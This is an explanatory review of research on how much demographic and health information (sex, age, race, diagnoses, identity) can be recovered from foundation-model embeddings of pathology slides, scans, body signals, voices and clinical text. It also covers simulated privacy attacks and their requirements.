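The team trained a separate model for each of 69 combinations of organ and attribute, leaving out sex for organs such as the ovary and prostate. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this ten times with different random splits. For the six age groups and five categories of race, they computed an AUROC for each group against all the others and took the average. The table shows the results for some of the organs.

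| Organ | Patients | Sex | Age group | Self-reported race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach | 39,205 | 0.970 | 0.804 | 0.776 |
| Colon and rectum | 54,976 | 0.965 | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Thyroid | 3,197 | 0.931 | 0.770 | 0.714 |
| Skin | 29,581 | 0.912 | 0.766 | 0.793 |
| Breast | 37,426 | – | 0.882 | 0.750 |
| Lung | 2,715 | 0.660 | 0.732 | 0.626 |
| Brain | 2,323 | 0.604 | 0.601 | 0.540 |
| Pancreas | 814 | 0.594 | 0.545 | 0.526 |
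| Mean over organs | – | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |

Scores varied widely between organs. The number of patients probably explains part of this, since the pancreas had by far the fewest patients and the lowest scores. But the thyroid and the lung had similar numbers of patients, and the AUROC for sex was 0.931 for the thyroid and 0.660 for the lung. Scores also varied between groups of patients, which the averages don't show. Adults under 35 and over 74 were the easiest to identify by age, with AUROCs of 0.821 and 0.800, against 0.674 for people aged 55 to 64. For race, the AUROC was 0.753 for Black patients and 0.720 for White patients, but only 0.538 for the mixed category "Other".

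Balancing the groups in training made little difference. The mean AUROC fell by 0.006 for sex, 0.007 for age and 0.018 for race. The drop for race appeared in all 25 organs, so the unequal group sizes had apparently helped the probes predict race a little.

To control for diagnosis, Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract diagnoses from the pathology reports, turned them into embeddings, and grouped similar diagnoses into clusters. The clusters differed in age. In breast tissue, for example, people aged 20 to 34 made up 30.3% of the fibroadenoma cluster but only 10.2% of all cases. Even so, when the team computed the AUROC separately within each cluster, the mean fell by only 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex.

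The AUROC fell more in some organs. For age in the liver, it fell from 0.669 to 0.604, which is more than a third of its margin above chance. For sex in lymph nodes, it fell from 0.960 to 0.927. Sex and diagnosis were more closely related there than in any other organ, probably because surgeons often remove lymph nodes when they operate on breast cancer.

In a more demanding test, the team retrained the models on small groups of cases with similar diagnoses, with each group containing one case from every demographic category. The mean AUROC for sex was 0.697, compared with 0.822 under ordinary balanced training. When the researchers formed groups in the same way without matching the diagnoses, the AUROC was 0.702, so matching accounted for only about 0.005 of the drop. The rest came from the grouped training, which used far fewer cases in each round for the larger organs. For age, the AUROC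 was 0.653 with matching and 0.670 without, and for race it was 0.594 with matching and 0.607 without.

Several signals remained strong under matched training. The AUROC was 0.865 for sex in stomach tissue, 0.816 for age in breast tissue and 0.728 for race in skin. Skin pigment is an obvious possible explanation for the race signal, though doctors may also take biopsies for different reasons in different groups. The breast's milk-producing lobules shrink with age. For the stomach, Chen and colleagues suggest differences between men and women in cancer subtypes and in the lining's response to infection. They found these explanations through an AI-assisted literature search and present them as hypotheses for others to test.

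All the study's data came from one health system that stains and scans its slides centrally. This reduces the problem of hospital signatures, but nobody knows how well the models would do on slides from other systems. The diagnosis clusters are coarse, so two patients in the same cluster may differ in how ill they are or which part of the body the sample came from. For age, the team split the data by case instead of by patient, because patients get older between visits. Someone with two biopsies a year apart could be in both the training and the test data, which may have inflated the age results. The effect is probably small, as patients had only 1.27 cases on average.

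### Chest CT scans

Zheng and colleagues published an early result for three-dimensional scans in 2024. They used embeddings of chest CT scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study of lung cancer screening, and compared linear probes with probes built from decision trees. No patient was in both the training and the test data. The AUROC for sex was 0.998, which is almost perfect. (Brain MRI is less uniform, and in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* the accuracy for sex depended heavily on the encoder.)

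Age predictions had a root-mean-square error of 3.8 years, a measure of typical error that gives large mistakes extra weight. The trial recruited only people aged 55 to 74, which makes a small error easier to achieve. If every age in that range were equally common, guessing the middle of the range for every patient would give an error of about 5.8 years.

The result for race shows the problem of unequal groups, because about 94% of the patients were White and the probe had few examples of anyone else. Its AUROC was 0.878, but its accuracy at naming each patient's race, averaged over the racial groups, was only 0.471. The lower figure is what matters to someone trying to infer a particular patient's race, so the AUROC alone would be misleading about the risk.

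### Deleting half of an X-ray embedding

In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few of the numbers in an embedding hold all the information about sex, which would let a hospital remove it by deleting them. They used chest X-rays from the Boston collection and from CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford, and two encoders, whose embeddings have 1,376 and 512 numbers.

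Small neural networks first learned to predict age, sex, ethnicity and type of health insurance, again with no patient on both sides of the split. The researchers then ranked the numbers in the embedding by how strongly the prediction responded to each, deleted the top 10%, 20% or 50%, and trained new networks on what was left. Even with half of the numbers gone, the AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01. The results for the other attributes barely changed. (Insurance is a surprising thing to read from an X-ray, but most Americans over 65 have Medicare, so a network that can estimate age can partly predict insurance.)

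A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an embedding has 512 independent, normally distributed numbers, and each is slightly higher in women, by a quarter of a standard deviation on average. A single number predicts sex poorly, with an AUROC of 0.57. But if a probe adds up n of them, the difference between women and men grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √n. The result is

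AUROC = Φ(0.25 · √n / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With all 512 numbers, the AUROC is above 0.999. With 256 it is still 0.998. The hospital would have to delete about 460 of the 512 to bring it down to 0.9.

Santos and colleagues conclude that demographic information is spread redundantly over the whole embedding, and their result fits that well. But the deletion could still have removed a lot of information. In the example, it removes half of the statistical evidence about sex, but the AUROC hardly changes because it is already close to its maximum. A harder task, or a probe with fewer training examples, might have shown a larger loss.

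Information spread over all the numbers may still be removable, because it can lie along a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of them. In the example, sex shifts all 512 numbers by the same amount, so the hospital could remove every trace of it by subtracting their average from each number. This would leave almost everything else intact. The experiment is a good argument against deleting individual numbers, but it provides little evidence about methods that remove a direction.

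### Thirteen detectors that partly agree

Any one test can mislead, so researchers might run many and look for agreement. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods for detecting demographic information in chest X-ray embeddings. Some are probes, while others look for clusters of similar patients or compare a classifier's results between groups. On the Stanford X-rays, with seven encoders, 6 to 8 of the 13 methods detected sex, and 6 or 7 detected age and race. On the Boston X-rays, with four encoders, 5 or 6 detected sex, and 5 detected age and race.

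These counts overstate the agreement. The researchers also ran the methods on random numbers that contained no demographic information, and three methods reported a detection every time. Without those three, only 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 methods detected an attribute in the Stanford data, and 2 or 3 in the Boston data. A fourth method failed the same check on embeddings of 512 numbers. RAD-DINO's embeddings are longer, at 768 numbers, so arguably that method should be excluded there too. Excluding it would leave a single detection, by a clustering method, for age and race in RAD-DINO's embeddings of the Boston X-rays.

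The probe detected sex with most encoders but never detected age or race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the embeddings store race less linearly than sex, so an audit that uses only probes could wrongly declare an embedding safe. That may be true, but the result for age suggests a simpler explanation, that the detection threshold hid attributes the probe could read. In the earlier study by Santos and colleagues, neural networks reliably predicted age from chest X-ray embeddings. The newer study used at most 2,000 X-rays per collection and counted a detection only when the probe's score passed a fixed threshold, so a readable attribute that fell short of the threshold would look the same as an absent one. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can hide real differences between attributes.

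Cajas and colleagues also repeated the tests among patients with the same diagnosis. Without the three faulty methods, which also respond to random numbers, an average of 3.6 out of 10 detected sex in the Stanford data and 3.3 detected race, so disease alone probably doesn't explain the detections. The results for X-rays with no sign of disease are harder to interpret. Of all 13 methods, 5 detected sex in the Boston data but only 1 did in the Stanford data, and it was one of the faulty three. They attribute the difference to the institutions and their patients. Sample size could also explain it, since the Stanford group had 259 X-rays and the Boston group 545.

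### Race in X-rays and the search for a cause

The best-known finding in this area is that neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks directly on images labelled by race, rather than probing frozen embeddings. On chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data, the networks achieved AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists had widely assumed that such predictions were close to impossible, and no one has identified a feature in the images that would let a human expert make them.

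Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, diagnosis and body build reached 0.65. Networks trained on images from one hospital or one type of machine still predicted race well, and networks that received only a ninth of each image did too in most cases.

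Heart ultrasound gave a different result. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on ultrasound videos from one hospital system and tested them on another. The AUROC was 0.85 for sex but only 0.63 to 0.71 for race. They then varied the training data, from sets in which White patients and other patients had the same mix of men and women to sets in which all the White patients were men and all the others were women. They did the same with age. Depending on the mix, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. The network could evidently use sex or age as a substitute for race, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that this explains much of such models' apparent ability to predict race.

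This can't be the whole explanation for the X-ray results, because even the true age, sex, diagnosis and body build together gave only 0.65 there. An unmeasured factor, such as differences in how technicians take the images, could still be responsible. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) supports this possibility. The evidence for sex and age is more straightforward. Both have well-known effects on the heart's structure, and in the ultrasound study, changing the racial mix of the training data had little effect on how well the networks predicted them.

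### What a successful probe proves

When a probe can predict an attribute for people who were not in its training data, this shows that anyone with the embeddings and enough labelled examples could predict it too. The probe's score is a minimum, because a better probe or more examples might raise it.

The proof applies only to the encoder tested. Networks can predict sex and age from photographs of the retina, but an embedding of the same photograph may not reveal them. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) describes an encoder that learned to recognise individual eyes. Its embeddings distinguished one eye from another very clearly, but logistic regression could predict demographics and disease from them only weakly. The pattern of blood vessels is probably enough to tell eyes apart, in which case storing sex or age would add little. These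 embeddings are still not private, because their purpose is to identify the patient.

A probe also can't show why an attribute is readable. The AUROC of 0.970 for sex in stomach tissue could come from anatomy, infection or how doctors choose patients for biopsy. The cause matters because a signal from anatomy should appear at any hospital, while one from local practice may not.

A probe also does not show whether a diagnostic model uses the attribute, as both Chen and colleagues and Cajas and colleagues stress, or whether anyone is harmed. Testing for use requires an experiment that changes the embedding. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), for example, removes sex and age and compares the effect with that of removing directions built from randomly reassigned labels.

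## What probes find in embeddings of body signals, voices and text

A person's sex or age can get into an embedding in several ways. A pulse wave changes shape as the arteries stiffen with age, a recording carries the pitch of the speaker's voice, and a hospital note may begin "62-year-old woman". A probe may recover sex or age in each case, but the source of the information affects who could repeat the inference and what might prevent it.

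### A sensor in the bed

In *BCG-FM*, Kjaer, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder at Eight Sleep, which sells beds with built-in sensors. A strip under the surface measures the body's slight recoil with every heartbeat and breath, a signal called a ballistocardiogram. The training data covered about two million hours of sleep from 136,575 people. As in Apple's study of watch data, both recordings in a positive pair came from the same person, here from different nights up to 90 days apart. The encoder turns each minute into an embedding of 256 numbers.

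The age test used a person-disjoint split and included only people whose recordings the encoder had never processed. Among people aged 18 to 70, a linear probe on each person's averaged embedding was off by 3.72 years on average. The headline error of 3.26 years comes from a small transformer that takes a whole night of embeddings in order as input, so it applies only to someone who has the full sequence.

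The probe needs few labels. Trained on 50 people of known age, it had an average error of 5.45 years over all ages. With 500 people, the error fell to 4.38 years, slightly lower than that of a network the team trained from scratch on the raw recordings of 3,372 people.

An error in years means little unless we know how much ages varied in the test group. Kjaer and colleagues compare their model with SleepFM, which learned from sleep-laboratory recordings. Each model accounted for 77% or 78% of the variation in age, but SleepFM's average error was far larger, at 7.33 years, probably because the people in the sleep-laboratory data varied more in age.

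The team also probed for 15 self-reported health conditions. The table compares the embedding's AUROC with that of a baseline using only age, sex and BMI.

| Condition | Age, sex and BMI | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.786 | 0.853 |
| High blood pressure | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Sleep apnoea | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| Heart conditions | 0.669 | 0.726 |
| Asthma or chronic lung disease | 0.565 | 0.645 |
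| Thyroid disorder | 0.694 | 0.659 |
| Irregular heartbeat | 0.474 | 0.479 |
| Mean of all 15 | 0.637 | 0.678 |

On average, age, sex and BMI account for about three-quarters of the embedding's margin over chance. Someone who already knows these facts would learn fairly little more about most conditions, but anyone who doesn't gains the whole margin. The embedding predicts irregular heartbeat no better than chance, which is surprising for a heart sensor, although unreliable self-reports could explain it.

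The disease scores may also be a little too high, because the people in the disease test, unlike those in the age test, had contributed unlabelled recordings to the encoder's training. Tests on outside data were small. In one group of 85 people, the embedding detected heart failure with an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.645 for the baseline. But in the same group, the baseline alone detected atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, with an AUROC of 0.994. Kjaer and colleagues suspect that this score reflects demographics or how the dataset was put together. They didn't probe for sex, though sex was almost perfectly readable in Apple's pulse embeddings, which came from a very similar training design.

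### Heart and pulse "fingerprints"

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Biosignal Fingerprinting*, trained an encoder on 3.41 million ten-second recordings that combine an ECG with a pulse signal. They trained the network to fill in hidden stretches of both signals and to match recordings from the same patient. They call the resulting embeddings "biosignal fingerprints".

A classifier using the frozen encoder's embeddings predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.900 and high blood pressure with an AUROC of 0.877. Its age predictions accounted for 61% of the variation in age. Embeddings from MOMENT, a general-purpose time-series model, gave an AUROC of only 0.656 for gender, so training on heart signals seems to help a great deal.

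Liu and colleagues call their method linear probing, but their classifier was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, so the results don't show that a linear probe would do as well. They split the data by patient when training the encoder but don't say whether they did the same for the classifier, so its scores may be too high. They also give no age-only baseline for the blood pressure result, so it's unclear how much of the 0.877 comes from recognising older patients.

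### A pulse signal and 1,468 diagnoses

Nie, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyPPG*, tested a much wider range of conditions. They trained a pulse encoder to match each ten-second recording with the ECG taken at the same time, using more than 100,000 hours of data from about 59,000 people. The ECG embeddings came from a frozen model trained on diagnosis labels, so the pulse encoder's training was only partly self-supervised.

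The team then tried to predict 1,468 diagnoses in 15,759 new patients. The AUROC was at least 0.70 for 307 diagnoses, including 230 outside the circulatory system. It was 0.81 for dementia, 0.77 for Parkinson's disease, 0.75 for chronic kidney failure and 0.72 for glaucoma. Every diagnosis had more than 100 cases in the test set, so scores this high are unlikely to be due to chance.

These figures come from an encoder that Nie and colleagues retrained in full on diagnosis labels for this experiment, not from a frozen embedding. The results show how much health information a pulse recording can contain, but someone who holds only the original embeddings might recover less. The model beat a baseline of age, sex and race for only 57.4% of the diagnoses. Dementia and glaucoma become more common with age, so a model that can estimate age from the pulse will partly predict both.

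A linear probe on frozen embeddings of data from consumer devices estimated age with an average error of 6.08 years. Seven other encoders, including two general-purpose time series models, had errors between 6.08 and 6.47 years, so the choice of encoder hardly mattered for age. That dataset doesn't identify individuals, so the same person could be in both the training and test data. In another dataset, a probe distinguished 35 people from one another with an AUROC that rounds to 1.00.

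### Medical benefit or leakage

The papers on these three models present their results as medical progress. Kjaer and colleagues value the bed sensor because it monitors people every night without effort from them. But people can also forget about such a sensor, and an insurer could use its embeddings to estimate their age and judge whether they are likely to have diabetes.

Liu and colleagues call their fingerprints "privacy-preserving", although their paper reports how well the fingerprints predict age and gender. They mean that a hospital can share these embeddings without sharing the raw waveforms, which is a narrow kind of privacy. Even that is doubtful, because anyone with the embeddings and the model's decoders could reconstruct the ECG and pulse waveforms, though the results are far from exact.

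### Voices in embeddings built for other sounds

Smart speakers and wearables can listen for alarms, breaking glass or coughing. Some systems send a server an embedding of the sound instead of the recording. Chhaglani (2027), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, tested whether this is safer, using four common encoders for general sounds: CLAP, PANNs, AST and YAMNet. These encoders were trained on sound labels or written descriptions, so they are not strictly self-supervised.

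The test used 100 two-second clips of speech from three men and two women. A linear probe was trained on one clip from each person and tested on identifying the speaker in new clips. Its accuracy, averaged over the speakers, was 0.72 with CLAP, 0.52 with PANNs, 0.51 with AST and 0.43 with YAMNet. All four results were above the 0.20 expected from guessing, although none of these encoders was built to recognise speakers.

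Probes for gender scored from 0.73 with YAMNet to 1.00 with CLAP. Clips from the same five people could appear in both the training and test data, which weakens this evidence. Chhaglani acknowledges that the gender results may not carry over to new speakers.

### Sex, age and accent in speaker embeddings

Software that verifies callers by voice uses embeddings designed to tell people apart. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* tested an encoder that produces such embeddings on recordings of volunteers from Mozilla's Common Voice collection. The encoder was trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method, on two distorted copies of each recording. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) used recordings of celebrities and ECAPA-TDNN, an encoder trained with speaker labels. Both studies tested people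 who were not in the probe's training data.

The table gives the accuracy for a single recording, with the accuracy of guessing in brackets. The first study used linear probes and the second used small neural networks.

| Attribute | SimCLR embeddings | ECAPA-TDNN embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 (0.50) | 0.99 (0.55) |
| Age group, three categories | 0.38 (0.33) | 0.76 (0.71) |
| Accent, five or 29 categories | 0.26 (0.20) | 0.64 (0.39) |
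| Profession, six categories | – | 0.53 (0.42) |

In both columns, age seems easier to predict than accent. But age has fewer categories, so guessing is right more often. A fairer comparison is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that the probe achieves:

(accuracy − guessing) / (1 − guessing)

For ECAPA-TDNN, this score is 0.98 for gender, 0.41 for accent, 0.19 for profession and 0.17 for age. For the SimCLR embeddings, it is 0.79 for gender, 0.08 for accent and 0.07 for age. Gender is clearly the easiest to predict, and age is either the hardest or about as hard as accent. The SimCLR study ranks age ahead of accent, but on raw accuracy. Its review of earlier work on other encoders puts age last.

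Even the gender result for SimCLR needs a caveat, because about 80% of the speakers were men and a probe that always predicted "male" would be right roughly 80% of the time.

Although age was the hardest attribute to predict, the same review describes probes that estimated it from other speaker embeddings with an average error of about 4.9 years, which is close enough for many purposes. Accuracy also rose when Rahman and colleagues combined predictions from several hundred recordings per person, reaching 0.83 for age, 0.75 for accent and 0.60 for profession.

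It's surprising that a probe can predict profession from a voice embedding, since politicians and actors presumably have similar vocal cords. The probe may rely on speaking style, or on gender and nationality, which vary between professions. It may also rely on the setting, because the recordings come from YouTube, where a speech in a hall sounds different from an interview in a studio.

### Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease in speech

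Parkinson's disease affects the muscles people use to speak, and researchers try to detect it from speech with much the same tools as a privacy probe. *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease* (2026) uses recordings of people repeating syllables quickly. Three frozen self-supervised encoders, HuBERT, WavLM and XLS-R, turn the recordings into embeddings. The method averages these into one embedding per speaker and trains a logistic regression to separate patients from healthy speakers. It also shifts the embeddings from other languages towards those of the target language, so that differences between languages don't obscure differences in health.

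Someone with stored voice embeddings and some labelled patients could do the same. It is less certain that the result would be informative about a stranger. *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (2026) points out that speech encoders learn almost entirely from healthy speech, and that their embeddings also encode the speaker's gender and the collection a recording came from. If a clinic recorded its patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another, a probe could score well by detecting the room.

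The same work questions whether these probes detect Parkinson's disease specifically. Most studies compare patients only with healthy people, so a classifier might be detecting signs that several brain diseases share. This matters a lot for diagnosis but less for privacy, because most people would still be concerned if a stranger could infer that they had a brain disease, even without knowing which one.

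Sex is another possible confounder, because Parkinson's disease is more common in men. *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026) examines this in controlled experiments that vary the sex of the training and test speakers and how closely the groups match demographically.

Research on Alzheimer's disease has had similar problems. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) examines whether acoustic factors drive the predictions of speech-based tests. It cites an earlier report of a "Clever Hans effect" in such tests, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize* (2026) addresses why such screening fails to carry over from one collection of recordings to another. A high score within one collection is therefore weak evidence that speech embeddings reveal these diseases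 in people recorded elsewhere.

### Recorded race in a language model's vectors

A language model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every word or part of a word in its input. A hospital that uses a model to summarise notes might store some of these vectors for search or monitoring and let staff see them but not the notes. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and discharge notes from a Boston hospital to test whether such vectors reveal the race recorded in a patient's file.

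The study compared two ways of representing a note. The "last-token" vector comes from the final position of the input, just before the model starts to write its summary. The "mean-pooled" vector is the average over all positions, a common choice for search.

About 72% of the notes in the cleaned data came from White patients, so the team tested on a balanced set of 2,500 notes, with 500 from each of five groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other). No patient was in both the training and test data. A linear probe identified the patient's group correctly about 23% of the time with the last-token vector and about 32% with the mean-pooled one, compared with 20% for guessing.

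With equal numbers of men and women, probes predicted gender with 76.9% accuracy from the last-token vector and 99.7% from the mean-pooled one. Liu and colleagues suggest that mean pooling does better because it gathers cues from the whole note. The last-token vector may lose some of these cues because the model uses it to choose the next word. Additional training to hide race in the last-token vector left race almost as easy to predict from the mean-pooled one as before, so a test of one vector is weak evidence about the other.

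The near-perfect gender score probably reflects explicit mentions of gender in the notes. The dataset includes only notes with a section headed "Sex", and clinical prose is full of "he" and "she", so an encoder that preserved only the obvious content of the text would score very well.

For recorded race, by contrast, the mean-pooled vector revealed about as much as ordinary clinical prose did. A simple classifier trained on the words and word pairs in the model's summaries identified race correctly 33.5% of the time, compared with 32.8% on summaries that hospital staff wrote. Fewer than 1% of the model's summaries named a racial or ethnic group, so most of the signal must come from other content. Liu and colleagues suggest that it comes from other illnesses, social history, medicines and patterns of care. They also stress that recorded race is an administrative category, which hospitals may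 enter incompletely or wrongly.

### Biology, recording conditions and plain statements

With a suitable encoder, probes can predict sex almost perfectly from embeddings of pulse signals, voices or notes. For pulse signals and voices, this is probably mostly because of bodily differences between the sexes. A probe that detects these differences has a good chance of working on recordings from another device or hospital, so an attacker could train it on public data and apply it to someone else's embeddings.

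If the recording conditions are the cause, the attacker needs labelled examples from the same source. That rules out many outsiders but not a hospital employee or a company's own analysts. Recording conditions may have affected the bed study, where the closest match to a person's embedding came from the same person 92.5% of the time. That person may have slept on the same mattress in both recordings, so the embeddings could match partly because of the bed. Researchers could test this by recording the same people on different beds.

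Explicit mentions of the patient's sex are the easiest cause of the probe's accuracy to test for. Researchers could delete the "Sex" section of a note, replace the pronouns, recompute the embedding and see how far the accuracy falls. If it falls a lot, a hospital could hide much of the information by editing its notes before encoding them. The results for race suggest that such editing has limits, because the remaining medical and social details can still be informative.

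Age is harder to compare across these media because the studies measure it differently. Long recordings of the heartbeat or pulse allow estimates within three or four years in some groups, while the probes in the two voice studies above could barely sort speakers into three broad age groups from a single clip. The amount of data per person may explain part of this gap. The bed probe averaged whole nights of recordings, and the voice probes improved with more speech.

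Evidence about illness is the weakest, mainly because age and sex predict so many diseases. The bed study and *AnyPPG* both compared their predictions with a demographic baseline and found that the baseline explained much of the apparent success.

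## Simulated attacks on released embeddings

A successful probe shows that someone could infer sex or illness from an embedding. Whether an outsider who obtains a hospital's embeddings could do so depends on what else they have. Researchers study this by simulating attacks. They first specify what the attacker knows and wants, called a threat model, then measure how often the attack succeeds.

### What an attacker needs

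Suppose the example hospital's file of X-ray embeddings and diagnoses leaks, and the attacker has no names or images. The table lists the main attacks and what each requires.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | A withheld fact, such as sex | The embedding, and labelled embeddings of other people from the same encoder |
| Linkage | That two records belong to the same person | The embedding, the encoder and another record of that person |
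| Re-identification | Who the person is | The same as for linkage, with a name on the other record |
| Reconstruction | The original text, image or recording | The embedding, the encoder and many example inputs |
| Membership inference | That a person's record was in a model's training data | Access to the model and, usually, the person's record |

The encoder is often the easiest of these to get, because developers publish many encoders. With it, the attacker can compute embeddings for any X-rays they have, including those in public collections that list each patient's sex and age.

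An attacker can run attribute inference on everyone in the file at once, but linkage requires a second record of each victim, which is much harder to get in bulk. A clinic employee might have such a record if a patient had scans both at the clinic and at the hospital that released the embeddings. The employee could already infer the patient's sex from the clinic's X-ray, so the main gain from a match is whatever the hospital stored with the embedding, such as a diagnosis.

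### Why a rare illness is harder to infer than sex

As in the earlier example of a rare diagnosis, an attack on a rare condition produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 2% of 10,000 patients have a condition, and a probe detects 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity). It flags 160 of the 200 patients who have the condition and 980 of the 9,800 who don't. The share of flagged patients who have it is

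160 / (160 + 980) ≈ 14%

Suppose a probe for sex has the same error rates and half of the patients are women. It labels 4,000 of the 5,000 women and 500 of the 5,000 men as women, so 89% of the patients it labels as women are women. It labels 85% of all patients correctly, and many real probes for sex do better.

Even so, the flag raises the probability of the condition from 2% to 14%. This is of little use to a blackmailer who needs to be right about one person, but could be very valuable to an insurer pricing thousands of policies.

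An attacker can also flag only the clearest cases, which misses most patients with a diagnosis but allows fair confidence about a few. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested a model that generates likely future entries for a patient's health record. They gave it the first 50 entries of each record, after removing any directly related to the diagnosis, and flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the generated futures. About 6% of the patients had a mental health diagnosis. Of the patients flagged for one, 72% had it, but the flags found only 11% of the cases. For infectious diseases, 41% of the flags were right and they found 2% of the cases.

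### Attacks without matching labelled data

Some attackers lack labelled embeddings from the encoder they are targeting. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) tested whether they could reuse a decoder trained for a different encoder. A decoder is a model that predicts attributes from embeddings. The test used electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and three frozen encoders: BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT. The attributes were spectral features, which measure the signal's strength at each frequency. Tai didn't test sex or age.

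Suppose the decoder comes from BIOT and the released embeddings come from LaBraM. The attacker first trains the decoder, a linear model that predicts the spectral features from BIOT embeddings. The attacker then trains a second linear model, the "bridge", to convert LaBraM embeddings into BIOT embeddings, using recordings that both encoders have processed. Finally, the attacker converts the LaBraM embeddings of new people with the bridge and applies the decoder to the result.

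Tai used recordings from 20 people, 13 for training and 7 for testing, and repeated the test with five random splits. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true features, minus the best correlation obtained with random or shuffled embeddings. Average scores for the six encoder pairings ranged from 0.24 to 0.44, and every 95% confidence interval was above zero. Neural networks trained directly on the target encoder's embeddings scored between 0.28 and 0.40, so going through another encoder lowered the score only slightly.

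The bridge is of limited help to an attacker, because fitting it requires recordings processed by both encoders, and someone who has those can usually train a decoder for the target encoder directly. The result is more interesting as evidence that three models with different designs and training data store spectral information similarly enough for a linear model to translate between them.

Tai also offers a theorem about why the transfer works. In its simplest form, with a perfect bridge and no noise, it states that

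score ≥ √β − ρ

where β is the overlap between the spectral information the two encoders expose, from 0 to 1, and ρ is the highest correlation obtained with the random or shuffled embeddings. Working backwards from the average scores gives values of β between about 0.06 and 0.20. Tai presents these as minimum values, but the inequality makes them maximum values, because a larger β would require a higher score than the one observed. The experiment therefore supports the transfer much better than it supports this account of it.

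Spectral features mean little to most people, so Tai also tried to predict which of five sleep stages a person was in. A logistic regression on LaBraM embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 51% for people outside its training data, against 20% for guessing. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each sleep stage, so common stages don't dominate it. Each test set had only five people.

Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, describe an attack that needs no labelled examples. They studied language models split across several machines. The first machine passes the user's text through the early layers and sends on only the resulting vectors, called hidden states. Many people assume this protects privacy. The attack, IR-AIA, takes a list of candidate values for an attribute and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the hidden states.

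In some layers, nearly all vectors point in similar directions, so the attack has to correct for this or every candidate looks like a good match. It also has to compare each candidate with short runs of neighbouring vectors instead of single ones, because language models split many words into pieces. In the best cases, the top candidate was correct 99.7%, 98.0% and 98.6% of the time on the three datasets.

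Hidden states contain a vector for each word or part of a word, so they are far more detailed than a single embedding of a whole document. If the text mentions the attribute, the attack may mostly be finding that mention. The attack also needs word vectors that the attacker can compare with the target. An encoder trained only on X-rays doesn't provide these, but one trained to match X-rays with text does, so a similar attack on its embeddings might work.

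### Brain scans and five encoders

In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues tested attribute inference and linkage on the same embeddings. In their threat model, a hospital releases embeddings of brain scans, and the attacker has the public encoder and a separate set of scans.

The study used two collections of scans, each including both people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people. OASIS-2 has 150 people with two to five scans each, taken at least a year apart. MIRIAD has 69 people with up to 12 scans each, taken between two weeks and two years apart. The team left out 185 MIRIAD scans that repeated another scan from the same session. None of the encoders was trained on either collection.

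The five encoders were trained in different ways, but none was trained to match scans of the same person. AnatCL was trained on brain scans to give similar embeddings to people of similar anatomy and age. 3D-Neuro-SimCLR and Brain-MRI-SSL used contrastive training on distorted copies of brain scans. DINO-ViT was trained on ordinary photographs by self-distillation. SAM-Med3D was trained on labelled medical scans to outline organs, so it was not self-supervised.

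To link scans, the researchers took each scan in turn and searched all the others for the closest embedding, using the Canberra distance:

distance = Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / (|zₖ| + |z′ₖ|)

Here zₖ and z′ₖ are the k-th numbers in the two embeddings. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a few large numbers can't dominate the result. The attack succeeded if the closest scan came from the same person. To infer sex, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and tested it on people outside its training data.

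| Encoder | Scans matched, OASIS-2 | Scans matched, MIRIAD | Sex, balanced accuracy, OASIS-2 | Sex, balanced accuracy, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4% | 97.5% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5% | 97.1% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6% | 97.3% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Guessing | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50% | 50% |

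AnatCL was the best encoder for linking scans and the worst for inferring sex, in both collections. SAM-Med3D was the worst for linking scans and the second best for inferring sex. A hospital that chose SAM-Med3D because its embeddings are hard to link would still expose most patients' sex.

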